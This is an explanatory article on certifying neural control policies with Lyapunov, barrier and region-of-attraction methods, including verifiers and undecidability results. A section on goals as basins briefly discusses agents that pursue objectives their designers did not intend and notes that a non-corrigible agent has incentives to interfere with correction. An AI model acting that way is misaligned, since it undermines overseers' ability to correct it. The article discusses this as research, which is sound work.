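# Certifying that neural policies stay within their intended regions of state space: Lyapunov and region-of-attraction methods

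## What a certificate says about a policy and a region

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a changing system behave as its designers want, such as keeping an aircraft level or a robot on its feet. Engineers increasingly use neural networks for this job. These networks learn how to act from data or from trial and error, and nobody can check their inner workings by reading them. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof about a system controlled by such a network. It proves that the system will stay in a stated region from every starting point in that region, and usually also that it will settle at a chosen place. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the central idea in 1892. It interests researchers who worry about the goals of AI systems, because a system that returns after every push looks much like an agent that holds to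 its goal. The likeness is looser than it first appears, and explaining its limits requires some definitions.

### States, policies and regions

The *state* of a system is the list of variables that, together with the policy, determines what the modelled system does next. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum passing through the bottom may be swinging either way. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that maps states or sensor readings to actions. The policy and the system it acts on, called the plant, together form a *closed loop*. In the notation of *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding and proving certificates by machine, the plant changes at the rate f(x, u) in state x under action u, so under policy π the closed loop changes at the rate f(x, π(x)). This rate depends only on the state, because the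 policy determines the action. Every certificate is a statement about the closed loop, not about the network alone.

An *equilibrium* is a state at which the closed loop stands still. The *target set* is the set of states that the designers want the policy to reach and stay in, often a single equilibrium. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. It is also called the basin of attraction, and the Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. An *invariant set* is a set that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. A set can be invariant without attracting anything. For example, a frictionless pendulum keeps its energy, so it repeats the same loop of angles and speeds forever and never comes to rest.

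Lyapunov's method is modeled on an energy argument for a pendulum with friction, which Tedrake (2024) works through in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT lecture notes. The pendulum's total energy changes at a rate of −b times the square of its speed, where b measures the friction. So the energy never rises, and it falls whenever the pendulum moves. One line of calculus is enough to show that the pendulum must end up at rest, even though there is no convenient formula for its motion.

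A *Lyapunov function*, V, generalises the energy. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere in some region, and decreases along every trajectory there (the *decrease condition*). A *sublevel set* of V is the set of states where V is at or below a chosen value. Suppose V decreases everywhere on a bounded sublevel set except at the target. Then no trajectory can leave the set, because V would have to increase, and every trajectory in it converges to the target, because V keeps decreasing. The sublevel set is therefore invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. A certificate is V together with a proof that it meets these conditions at *every* state of the region.

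### One example in full

Take a system with a single variable x, which changes at the rate

x′ = x + x³ + u

where u is the action. Left alone, with u = 0, it runs away from zero from any other starting point. The policy u = −2x pushes back in proportion to the distance from zero. (A neural network that computed the same numbers would get exactly the same certificate.) Putting the policy into the equation gives the closed loop

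x′ = x + x³ − 2x = −x + x³

which stands still at 0, at 1 and at −1. Now try V = x². Its rate of change is 2x times x′:

V′ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

The sign of V's derivative depends on 1 − x². V falls exactly where x is non-zero and between −1 and 1, holds steady at 1 and −1, and rises beyond them. Every sublevel set x² ≤ c with c below 1 passes the test, and together these sets fill the open interval (−1, 1). The true region of attraction is no larger, because a trajectory that starts at 1 or −1 stays there and one that starts beyond them moves away. So the certified region equals the true one. Tedrake, who analyses the same closed loop with V = ½x², calls the estimate "tight". For neural policies, the certified region is usually smaller than the true one.

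This equation has an exact solution, so one can compare the verdict with actual trajectories. A trajectory that starts at x₀ satisfies x(t)² = x₀²e^(−2t) / (1 − x₀² + x₀²e^(−2t)).

| Time | x, starting from 0.9 | x, starting from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 1.376 |
| 0.8 | 0.680 | 2.669 |
| 1 | 0.605 | none: x exceeds every bound near t = 0.876 |
| 2 | 0.269 | |
| 3 | 0.102 | |

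At 0.9 the policy pushes inward with 1.8 and the plant pushes outward with 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629, so the net push is inward by 0.171. At 1.1 the policy pushes inward with 2.2, but the plant pushes outward with 2.431. The net outward push keeps growing as x increases, because x³ grows faster than x. The certificate requires only the sign of one expression over an interval, so the method can be applied to systems whose equations nobody can solve. SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a software demonstration, uses the same equation to test a neural Lyapunov function on the interval from −2 to 2, where the true region of attraction is known to be (−1, 1).

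The result applies only to this particular policy. Under the policy u = −2x − x³, the same plant has the closed loop x′ = −x, which returns to zero from every state. So at every non-zero state, some action makes x² fall. Control theorists call a function with this property a control Lyapunov function, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a neural version jointly with a neural policy in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. The existence of such a function shows that the plant allows a good policy, but not that the installed policy is good. Cao and colleagues therefore check their functions against a specific policy, whereas some earlier work checked only whether a suitable action exists at each state.

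### From checked states to a certified region

With a neural network in the loop, nobody can determine the sign of V′ by inspection. Designers typically train on sampled states and penalise each sample at which V fails to decrease. A penalty of zero shows that the samples pass but leaves the infinitely many states between them unchecked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore divide the domain into boxes and compute, for each box, an upper bound on the one-step change in V from any state inside it. A negative bound proves the decrease condition for the whole box.

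A domain in which V decreases at every state is not necessarily a region of attraction. A trajectory can leave the domain while V decreases, through a side where V is low, and enter states that haven't been checked. In discrete time, the state can also jump past the boundary in a single step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli handle this by adding a ring around the checked domain, wide enough to contain every state outside the domain that the system can reach from it in one step. Let c* be the lowest value of V in the ring, and suppose the system starts inside the domain at a state where V is below some c smaller than c*. After one step V is lower still, so the state can't be in the ring, where V is at least c*. It must still be in the domain with V below c, and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof therefore certifies only the part of the checked domain where V is below c.

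A smaller gap remains at the target itself. Close to equilibrium, V decreases less and less, and numerical solvers have difficulty distinguishing a tiny decrease from none, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the origin unchecked. They can then show, under some further conditions, that the state ends up *near* the target, which is weaker than converging to it but enough for many machines. Cao and colleagues still want to avoid this relaxation, among others, and pose all their problems with the exact conditions.

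Sometimes a policy only needs to keep the system in a safe set, whether or not it converges. A *barrier function* can certify this. Its sign marks the safe states, and its behaviour on the boundary, where it is zero, proves that trajectories do not cross. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that a Lyapunov function shows that trajectories move to lower and lower levels and converge, while a barrier function shows only that they remain in the safe set, not where they go inside it.

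### Goals as basins

The idea that pursuing a goal resembles having a basin of attraction is older than AI safety. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, draw on the philosopher Ernest Nagel and on Gerd Sommerhoff for the idea that goal-directed systems show "persistence", a tendency to return to the trajectory they were on. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) goes further and interprets a goal as an attractor, a set of states toward which a dynamical system tends. The system then compensates for disturbances as long as it stays within the same basin.

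Alignment researchers mostly know the idea from Alex Flint's definition of an *optimizing system*. Such a system tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which builds on this definition, lists some of Flint's examples. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it ends at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts. A satellite is not, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one. A bottle cap is not one either, because it just keeps the water where it already is.

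By this standard, the closed loop x′ = −x + x³ is an optimizing system with target 0 and basin (−1, 1). The clause about perturbations adds almost nothing here, because a push from 0.3 to 0.7 moves the system to another state in the basin, which the proof already covers. The clause matters when a disturbance persists, or when it changes the policy or the plant rather than the state.

A weakness of Flint's definition is that it depends on how one chooses to describe the system. If we add to the example ten variables that each decay at the rate y′ = −y and never affect x, the target is still a single point, but the basin now includes every possible value of the ten new variables. By any measure that compares the size of the basin with the size of the target, the system is now a vastly more powerful optimizer, even though x behaves exactly as before. One can require the simplest description,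 but observers with different notions of simplicity will then disagree about how strongly the same object optimizes. The definition also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A satellite, for example, does return to its orbit if one counts its thrusters and guidance computer as part of the system. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of optimization. It counts even very simple attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and looks for the interesting cases among agents.

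The objection is less serious for a certificate, because someone chooses the variables before the proof begins and the theorem holds for those variables. But it still means that the size of a certified region does not measure how firmly an agent holds a goal.

### Two readings of "goal-preserving"

A "goal-preserving region" could mean a region from which the agent returns to the intended *states*, or one in which it keeps pursuing the intended *objective*. Lyapunov methods prove statements of the first kind. The one-variable system is enough to show that a region can fit either definition without fitting the other.

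The policy u = −2x pushes the state toward zero at x = 1.1, just as it does at 0.9. Its objective, to the extent that a formula has one, is the same at both points, but at 1.1 the plant's own dynamics are stronger than the control, so the state does not return to zero.

For the opposite case, suppose the designers want x at zero, and suppose that throughout development a marker, at position m, happens to sit at zero too. Consider a second policy:

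u = −x − x³ − (x − m) + (x − m)³

With m = 0 this reduces to −2x, so the two policies act identically at every state and have the same closed loop and the same certificate. If the marker moves to ½, the first policy still brings x to zero, but the second gives the closed loop x′ = −(x − m) + (x − m)³, which brings x to the marker from any start between −½ and 1½. The certificate for m = 0 was correct for both policies and does not distinguish them.

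A certificate can still expose a wrong objective in some cases. If we make m a state variable and require convergence to x = 0 for every value of m, the second policy fails. This works only if someone has thought to include in the model the variable that distinguishes the objectives, and only if the intended objective can be expressed as a set of states. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes a related point about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. There, a pattern's possible "behavioral objectives" are all the properties it reliably brings about across a given set of surroundings, and one pattern can have many. Similarly, the closed loop above, started anywhere in (−1, 1), reliably approaches zero and reliably gets within 0.1 of zero, and its behaviour in that region does not determine which of these is the goal. This is a practical concern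 because researchers have trained agents that competently pursue something their designers did not intend.

When alignment writers speak of basins, they often have the second reading in mind. The points in the basin are then agents' goals or designs, whereas in control theory they are states of the world. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that there is a broad basin of attraction around corrigibility, which is roughly an agent's disposition to help its overseers correct it. On his account, agents in general prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences, so a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences would tend to persist. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the *overseer's* preferences, even if its own match them imperfectly, so the error should shrink from one generation to the next. *The corrigibility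 basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats this picture as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its problems and fix them. On that view, corrigibility matters because an agent without it has incentives to interfere. On either view, a Lyapunov proof would need a variable that stands for the agent's goal and a rule for how the goal changes, and Christiano's verbal argument supplies neither.

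### What a person must supply first

Someone must specify a model, a target set and a perturbation set before a proof can start. The model consists of the rule by which the state changes and the domain over which that rule should hold. The target set is where trajectories should end up; a barrier function instead uses an unsafe set that they must avoid. The perturbation set contains the disturbances, errors and model changes that the certificate must allow for.

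An example from Cao and colleagues shows how much a specification includes. It gives the rates of change of two variables, starts trajectories within 0.6 of the origin, defines the unsafe set as a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), and limits each of two actions to between −1 and 1. A language model then proposes a policy and the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. The proof must establish four claims: the actions respect their limits, the barrier function is non-negative at every start, it is negative throughout the unsafe disc, and it rises along trajectories at every point of the unit circle, so that they turn back inward. All four hold, so trajectories from the permitted starts never leave the unit disc. The same proofs would still hold if that disc contained a second hazard that the specification omitted.

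The perturbation set limits the claim in the same way. According to *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026), a set is robustly invariant if the barrier inequality holds for every disturbance in a prescribed set, and the guarantee covers only those disturbances. In the one-variable example the perturbation set was empty. The coefficient of x³ was exactly 1 and no outside force acted, so the certificate covers only a displaced starting point. Letting that coefficient vary is enough to shrink the region.

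## What the theorems guarantee and how hard they are to apply

Given a fixed model, domain and target, a single theorem is enough to get a region of attraction from a decreasing function. The proof is short and shows what each assumption is for.

### Lyapunov's theorem and its proof

Write the closed loop as x′ = f(x), where f is smooth enough that each starting state has exactly one trajectory, and put the target equilibrium at 0. Let D be a closed, bounded domain with 0 in its interior, and let V be a continuously differentiable function on D. By the chain rule, V changes along a trajectory at the rate V′ = ∇V · f, which depends only on the current state. Pick a level c, and let Ω be the set of states in D where V ≤ c. Suppose that

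- V is zero at 0 and positive everywhere else in Ω,
- V′ is negative everywhere in Ω except at 0,
- V is greater than c at every point on the edge of D.

Then no trajectory that starts in Ω ever leaves it, and all of them converge to 0.

Ω is invariant because no trajectory can leave it. If one did, then at its last moment in Ω, V would be at most c, and the edge condition would put the state strictly inside D. The trajectory could then leave only if V rose above c. But V is decreasing at that state, unless the state is 0, where the state does not move.

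The state converges to the target. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the part of Ω where V ≥ L. That part is closed and bounded and does not contain the target, so V′ has a largest value on it, −m, with m > 0. V would then fall by at least m per unit of time and become negative after time V(x₀)/m, which is impossible. So L = 0, and since V is zero only at the target, the state approaches the target.

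In discrete time the closed loop is a map, x → F(x), and the decrease condition becomes V(F(x)) < V(x). The convergence argument still holds if F is continuous, with m now the smallest decrease in V per step. The invariance argument fails because the state can jump across the boundary of D in a single step, so one also has to check that F maps Ω into D, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do with their ring.

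When a claim covers the whole state space, the region has no edge, so V must grow without limit in every direction. This makes every sublevel set bounded, so the argument about m still works.

### How a trajectory leaks out

It is easy to forget the edge condition, because the other two look like the whole of Lyapunov's idea. Take the one-variable example from before and add a second variable that pushes on the first:

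x′ = −x + x³ + y,  y′ = −y

Let D be the square where x and y both lie between −0.9 and 0.9, and try V = x² + 2y². Then

V′ = −2x²(1 − x²) + 2xy − 4y²

On the square D, 1 − x² is at least 0.19, which is enough to make V′ negative everywhere except at the origin, so V passes the decrease test at every state of D. Yet a trajectory that starts at (0.8, 0.9) leaves D through the right-hand side after about 0.17 units of time, and V falls throughout, from 2.26 to about 1.97. Soon x passes 1, x³ exceeds x, and the state diverges to infinity.

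The lowest value of V on the edge is 0.81, at (±0.9, 0), so the theorem covers only the ellipse x² + 2y² < 0.81, about 56% of the square. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) makes the edge condition one of the explicit inequalities that a verifier must prove. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead states Lyapunov's theorem for a set that is already forward invariant, so anyone who uses that version has to prove invariance separately.

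A bounded domain also limits the region of attraction that can be found. *Learning Maximal Regions of Attraction on Compact Sets using Taylor Lyapunov Networks* (2024) aims to find the largest region of attraction that is forward invariant within the chosen domain. This excludes states in the true region of attraction whose trajectories leave the domain and later return.

### Converse theorems and Zubov's equation

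If the loop is stable under some policy, a Lyapunov function V exists in principle, even if nobody can find it. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) recount in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* that mathematicians proved this in a series of converse theorems in the mid-1900s. The theorems usually require that f is reasonably smooth and that the equilibrium is *asymptotically stable*, meaning that trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it.

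One way to build such a function is to charge the system for being away from the target. Choose a running cost ω that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and let U(x) be the total cost over the whole trajectory starting at x. As the trajectory proceeds, less cost remains, so U falls at exactly the rate ω. For x′ = −x + x³ with ω = x², the total comes to

U(x) = −½ ln(1 − x²)

which is finite between −1 and 1 and grows without limit at either end. Its sublevel sets fill the entire region of attraction, and control theorists call such a U a *maximal* Lyapunov function. The choice of cost matters. Liu gives the example x′ = −x − x⁵, where every trajectory converges, but the cost x² yields U = ½ arctan(x²), which never exceeds π/4. That U is not maximal, and a cost that grows quickly enough far from the target repairs it.

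The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov turned the idea into an equation. In the form that Li and colleagues use, one looks for an open set A, a function W on A and a function Ψ that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. W must be zero at the target, lie strictly between 0 and 1 in the rest of A, and approach 1 at the boundary of A and at infinity. It must also satisfy

∇W · f = −Ψ(1 − W)

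If it does, A is *exactly* the region of attraction, because the equation makes 1 − W grow at the rate Ψ(1 − W). In a finite time it can grow only by a finite factor, so it cannot get from zero to a positive value, and no trajectory can enter A from outside. An ordinary Lyapunov function satisfies only inequalities, so the region it certifies may stop well short of the boundary. *LyZNet* (2024), a paper on a software tool for neural Lyapunov functions, draws the same contrast.

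In the one-variable example, V = x² happens to solve Zubov's equation, since its derivative, −2x²(1 − x²), equals −Ψ(1 − V) with Ψ = 2x². This is why the certified region equalled the true region of attraction.

Closed-form solutions are rare because W has to encode what happens to every trajectory. Several groups train neural networks to satisfy the equation approximately.

### Stable systems without a polynomial certificate

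The converse theorems promise a function but not one of a convenient kind. Much of the software for finding Lyapunov functions searches among polynomials, because a computer can search efficiently for a polynomial V such that both V and −V′ are sums of squares. A small system shows what this can miss. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published it in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011):

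x′ = −x + xy,  y′ = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin:

V′ = 2x(−x + xy)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²] / (1 + x²)

Every term in the square bracket is non-negative, and x² + 2y² is zero only at the origin. V also grows without limit in every direction, so the result is global.

No polynomial can do the same. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) shows this from the exact solution. A trajectory that starts at (k, αk), with k and α above 1, reaches (e^(α(k−1)), α) after time ln k. With k = 5 and α = 2, it goes from (5, 10) to about (2981, 2) before turning back. A Lyapunov function would have to be lower at the second point than at the first. But as k increases, a polynomial's value grows exponentially at the second point and only polynomially at the first. The same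 argument rules out ratios of polynomials. The logarithm grows slowly enough that V still falls, from about 103 at (5, 10) to about 20 at (2981, 2).

A quadratic polynomial still works near the origin, where the system is close to a stable linear one. Functions of the form x² + ky² can certify ellipses of any width in the x direction, but none that reaches beyond |y| ≈ 2.6. Using the wrong kind of function therefore leaves part of the region of attraction uncertified, and in this case that part is infinite.

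For *homogeneous* systems, where every term has the same degree, Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that a polynomial would always be enough. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a counterexample that they found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and checked in the proof assistant Lean:

x′ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³,  y′ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

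In polar coordinates, the system becomes r′ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ) and θ′ = r². The state circles the origin, moving outward in some directions and inward in others, but gets closer to the origin on average. The function H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) cancels the oscillation exactly and decreases at the relative rate H′/H = −2r².

No polynomial can do this. A homogeneous candidate of degree 2N has the form r^(2N)p(θ), and the decrease condition requires w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g to be non-negative at every angle, where g = p′/(2Np). Since w is non-negative and averages 1, its Fourier coefficient at frequency 2 has size at most 1. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the corresponding coefficient of g is smaller than 1 in size, whatever the degree. The two coefficients would have to sum to −2.5 to match the −5 cos 2θ term, but their sum has size less than 2. In this example, no polynomial or other function with a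 convergent power series works, even in a tiny neighbourhood of the origin.

### What neural networks can represent

Neural networks are a richer family of candidate functions, but the standard theorem that they can approximate any smooth function and its derivative does not guarantee that the approximation is a valid Lyapunov function. Near the target, a Lyapunov function decreases so slightly along trajectories that a tiny approximation error can turn the decrease into an increase.

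Liu avoids this problem by multiplying a function V₀ that certifiably works very close to the target by a positive correction factor, giving H(x) = V₀(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)), where N is an ordinary network. The factor is 1 at the target, so H decreases in some neighbourhood of it whatever the network's weights are. The main theorem shows that for any bounded portion of the region of attraction, some function H of this form decreases throughout that portion, and that a sequence of such functions has invariant sublevel sets that together fill the whole region. As a test, Liu added higher-order terms to the planar system above, and verifiers confirmed a neural certificate for part of its region of attraction.

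So the form of the function need not exclude any of the region, provided two assumptions hold. A stable homogeneous part must dominate the dynamics close to the target, and f must be continuously differentiable. A policy built from smooth units can meet the second assumption, but ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, generally put kinks in f, and the theorem then does not apply. The theorem also does not bound the size of the network or guarantee that training will find it. In a ten-variable example, Liu tested about a million sampled states. Roughly half lay in the candidate region, and all of those passed, but Liu calls this numerical evidence, not a certificate.

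### How hard it is to decide stability

Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding local or global asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for polynomial systems of degree three, even homogeneous ones. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and "strongly" means that it stays NP-hard when all the coefficients are small numbers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide stability for every such system in time polynomial in the length of the input.

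The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dynamical system. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that make exactly one of the three terms in each clause true. Each instance of the puzzle defines a degree-four polynomial V that is positive everywhere away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The dynamical system is x′ = −∇V(x). If the puzzle has no solution, V is a Lyapunov function for this system. If it has one, the solution gives an equilibrium away from the origin, and a state that starts there stays there. Certificates are supposed to establish whether a given ball lies in the region of attraction and whether a ball is invariant. The same construction shows that the first question is NP-hard to decide, and a variant shows this for the second.

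Checking a V that someone has already proposed sounds easier, but in the worst case it is hard too. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, a paper that also presents a verifier, study Lyapunov functions built from ReLU units. Such a network divides the state space into polyhedra and is affine on each. They prove that deciding whether the network is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere in the domain is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a network that passes this test also satisfies the decrease condition is co-NP-complete as well. For problems in co-NP, a "no" has a short proof, here a single counterexample, while a "yes" may not have one. (This presupposes dynamics that a computer can evaluate exactly at the counterexample.)

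Verification is difficult partly because there can be so many polyhedra. Given a list of their corners, one can quickly check positivity by evaluating V at each corner. But a network with one hidden layer of 100 units can produce up to about 19 trillion polyhedra in ten dimensions, compared with at most 5,051 in two. The dynamics add to the difficulty. The decrease condition can be hard to check even on a single polyhedron, since the hardness proof needs only a quadratic function there.

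### Questions that no algorithm settles

In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm, however slow, can decide stability for all polynomial systems with rational coefficients, and he later conjectured that none can. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves the conjecture for the weaker notion of stability, in which trajectories that start near the equilibrium need only stay near it. The proof constructs, for each input to a certain computing machine, a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the machine eventually halts, and no algorithm can predict halting in general. The result holds for systems with five variables, but the question remains open for three and four.

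A month later, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) extended this to global asymptotic stability for every odd degree three or higher, given enough variables. Lean has checked the main theorems of both papers.

The undecidability is one-sided. Ahmadi and El Khadir had shown that every asymptotically stable homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function that is a polynomial divided by a power of x₁² + … + xₙ². A computer can therefore search degree by degree, and it will eventually find such a function if the system is stable. If the system is unstable, the search never ends, and no formula can give a degree at which it is safe to stop, because such a formula would decide stability.

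Shevchenko and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise-affine maps in three dimensions. ReLU networks compute exactly this class of maps, so no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for every discrete-time loop with a ReLU policy, even with three state variables.

The exact region of attraction can also be impossible to compute when the equilibrium is known to be locally stable. In *An analytic system with a computable hyperbolic sink*, Graça and Zhong (2014) construct a system from a computable formula whose equilibrium attracts nearby states exponentially fast, but whose basin no program can compute. Computing the basin would mean calculating, to any desired precision, each state's distance to the outside of the basin. Again the starting state encodes the input to a machine, and the equilibrium is its halting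 state. In *Robust non-computability of dynamical systems and computability of robust dynamical systems* (2023), they show that for some systems the basin remains uncomputable under small changes to the equations. They also show that the basins are computable for planar systems on a bounded domain if small perturbations preserve the overall pattern of trajectories.

Even when a basin of attraction is non-computable, one can certify any state inside it by simulating from that state, with rigorous error bounds, until the trajectory enters a small region already proven to lie in the basin. But no program can determine, in general, how much of the basin remains uncertified.

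### What this means for a particular policy

NP-hardness and undecidability results apply to algorithms that must answer correctly for every member of a family, so they leave open whether a given policy has a short proof. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that such results guarantee hard cases only as the number of variables grows, often without producing an example of practical size. The basin result is stronger because it concerns one fixed system, but Graça and Zhong built that system to simulate a computer.

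The NP-hardness proof also relies on a special class of systems, homogeneous cubic ones, which have no linear part and so converge more slowly than exponentially. When a policy makes the state converge exponentially near the target, a routine matrix calculation confirms local stability in polynomial time, but it does not give the size of the region of attraction, which is usually what people want to know.

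Designers who train the policy and V together can discard pairs that are slow to verify and keep one that is not, while those given a finished policy can vary only V. In either case, a completed proof is just as valid if similar policies or choices of V are hard to verify. A failed search is much less informative, because the closed-loop system may be unstable, V may have the wrong form, or a proof may exist that the verifier did not have time to find.

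## Computer-checked proofs for neural policies and the size of system they reach

A verifier can prove the decrease condition at infinitely many states by computing a bound that holds throughout a box of states. If the bound has the right sign, the condition holds everywhere in the box. If not, the verifier cuts the box in two and computes a new bound for each half. These bounds are usually tighter. Most of the methods below work this way, and they differ mainly in how they compute the bound and which dynamics and networks they can handle.

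### Bounding and splitting

For the earlier one-variable closed loop, x′ = x + x³ + u with u = −2x, the goal is to prove that V = x² decreases at every state from 0.1 to 0.9. V changes at the rate 2x·x′, and x is positive on this interval, so it is enough to show that x′ is negative.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, bounds each term separately. On this interval, x + x³ is at most 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629 and −2x is at most −0.2, so x′ is at most 1.429. This bound is correct but too loose to show that x′ is negative, because it adds the plant's term at x = 0.9 to the policy's term at x = 0.1. The mismatch is smaller on shorter intervals. Cutting the interval at 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.82 makes the bound negative on all six pieces, which completes the proof.

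Linear bound propagation needs only one piece, because it bounds each term by a straight line instead of a number. The terms x and −2x are straight lines already, and x³ stays below the line through its two endpoints, 0.91x − 0.09. Adding the three gives

x′ ≤ x + (0.91x − 0.09) − 2x = −0.09x − 0.09

which is negative on the whole interval. The lines compare the policy's push with the plant's push at the same x, which interval arithmetic cannot do.

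Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this for a whole closed loop. The user writes the condition as a single expression F, containing the policy, the plant and V, that should be positive on a box. The program breaks F into elementary steps, such as additions, products, sines and ReLU units, and computes a linear bound above and below each step. It then combines them into one linear lower bound for F:

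F(x) ≥ a·x + b

The right-hand side is lowest at a corner of the box, and the signs of a's coefficients determine which one. If the value there is positive, F is positive on the whole box. Otherwise the program splits the box. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

A ReLU unit adds no error if its input keeps the same sign throughout the box, because the unit is then linear. If the input can change sign, no line fits it exactly and the bound is looser, so larger networks tend to need smaller boxes. The program accepts most standard functions, including trigonometric ones, but it bounds the product of two variables loosely, because a flat surface fits the product poorly.

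Verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, because V′ is exactly zero at the target. Yarbrough and colleagues give the radius of this neighbourhood as about 10⁻⁶ for their own verifier, Hyperlyve, and about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for two tools that use the solver dReal.

### Three older methods

*Sum-of-squares programming* needs no splitting at all. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere, so one algebraic identity can cover every state. For the running example on the region x² ≤ c, with c below 1, the identity is

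−V′ = 2x²(c − x²) + 2(1 − c)x²

Inside the region, c − x² is non-negative, so the first term is too, and the second term is positive except at x = 0. In general, the computer searches for two sums of squares, a multiplier for c − V (here 2x²) and a remainder (here 2(1 − c)x²). This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices.

The method requires the dynamics, the policy and V to be polynomials, which rules out most unmodified neural policies. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, point out that it also cannot handle lidar readings capped at a maximum distance. The matrices also grow quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree six, the matrix has 10 rows with two variables, 84 with six and 455 with twelve.

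*Satisfiability solvers* look for a counterexample. The user writes a formula that describes one, such as a state in the domain at which V does not fall. If the solver proves that no state satisfies the formula, the condition holds throughout the domain. The usual choice is dReal, which accepts sines, exponentials and tanh units as well as polynomials. It works with a small numerical tolerance, so it returns either a proof that no counterexample exists or a box that may contain one if the inequalities are relaxed slightly. The proof is sound, but the box can be a false alarm. False alarms are unavoidable near the target, where V hardly falls.

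Such solvers slow down when the policy, the dynamics and V are nested in a single formula. In their 2025 paper on Zubov's equation, Li and colleagues timed dReal against α,β-CROWN on six test cases with two variables. dReal took 114 to 39,265 seconds per case, and α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds. dReal returned no answer on a cart-pole, a system with four state variables in which a cart balances a pole.

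*Mixed-integer programming* treats each ReLU unit as a switch. For a unit with output a and input z, where z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the encoding adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ hs,  a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, these inequalities force a = z, and if s = 0, they force a = 0. A solver can then find the worst change in V exactly by branching on the switches. The rest of the problem has to be piecewise linear, so the user must replace smooth dynamics with a piecewise-linear approximation. The number of switch settings can also double with each extra unit. Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to check a cart-pole model that other researchers had trained. It took 129 seconds, while the original mixed-integer check took 448 seconds. On a pendulum, the mixed-integer check was slightly faster, taking 7.8 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 11.3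 seconds and spent most of that time starting up.

### One affine piece at a time

Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, requires the Lyapunov function V to be a ReLU network. V therefore has a constant gradient g on each of its affine pieces. Its rate of change there is g · f(x), so only the closed-loop dynamics f are left to bound.

To list the pieces, the program starts with one, finds the flat faces around it and crosses each face by switching the units that turn on or off there. A small linear program tests whether the new combination of on and off units describes a piece with any volume. The search ends when no unvisited neighbour remains. In a deep network, the second layer cuts up each first-layer piece independently of the others, so the work can run in parallel on many processor cores. In a test of the enumeration alone, Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million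 pieces of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes. Two competing programs did not finish within an hour.

For each piece, the program checks that V is positive at the corners and then bounds g · f(x) by linear bound propagation and splitting. Bound propagation works on boxes, but the pieces are slanted, so the box around a piece also contains states outside the piece. If the first bound fails, the program tightens it by solving a linear program that uses the faces of the piece, before splitting the box.

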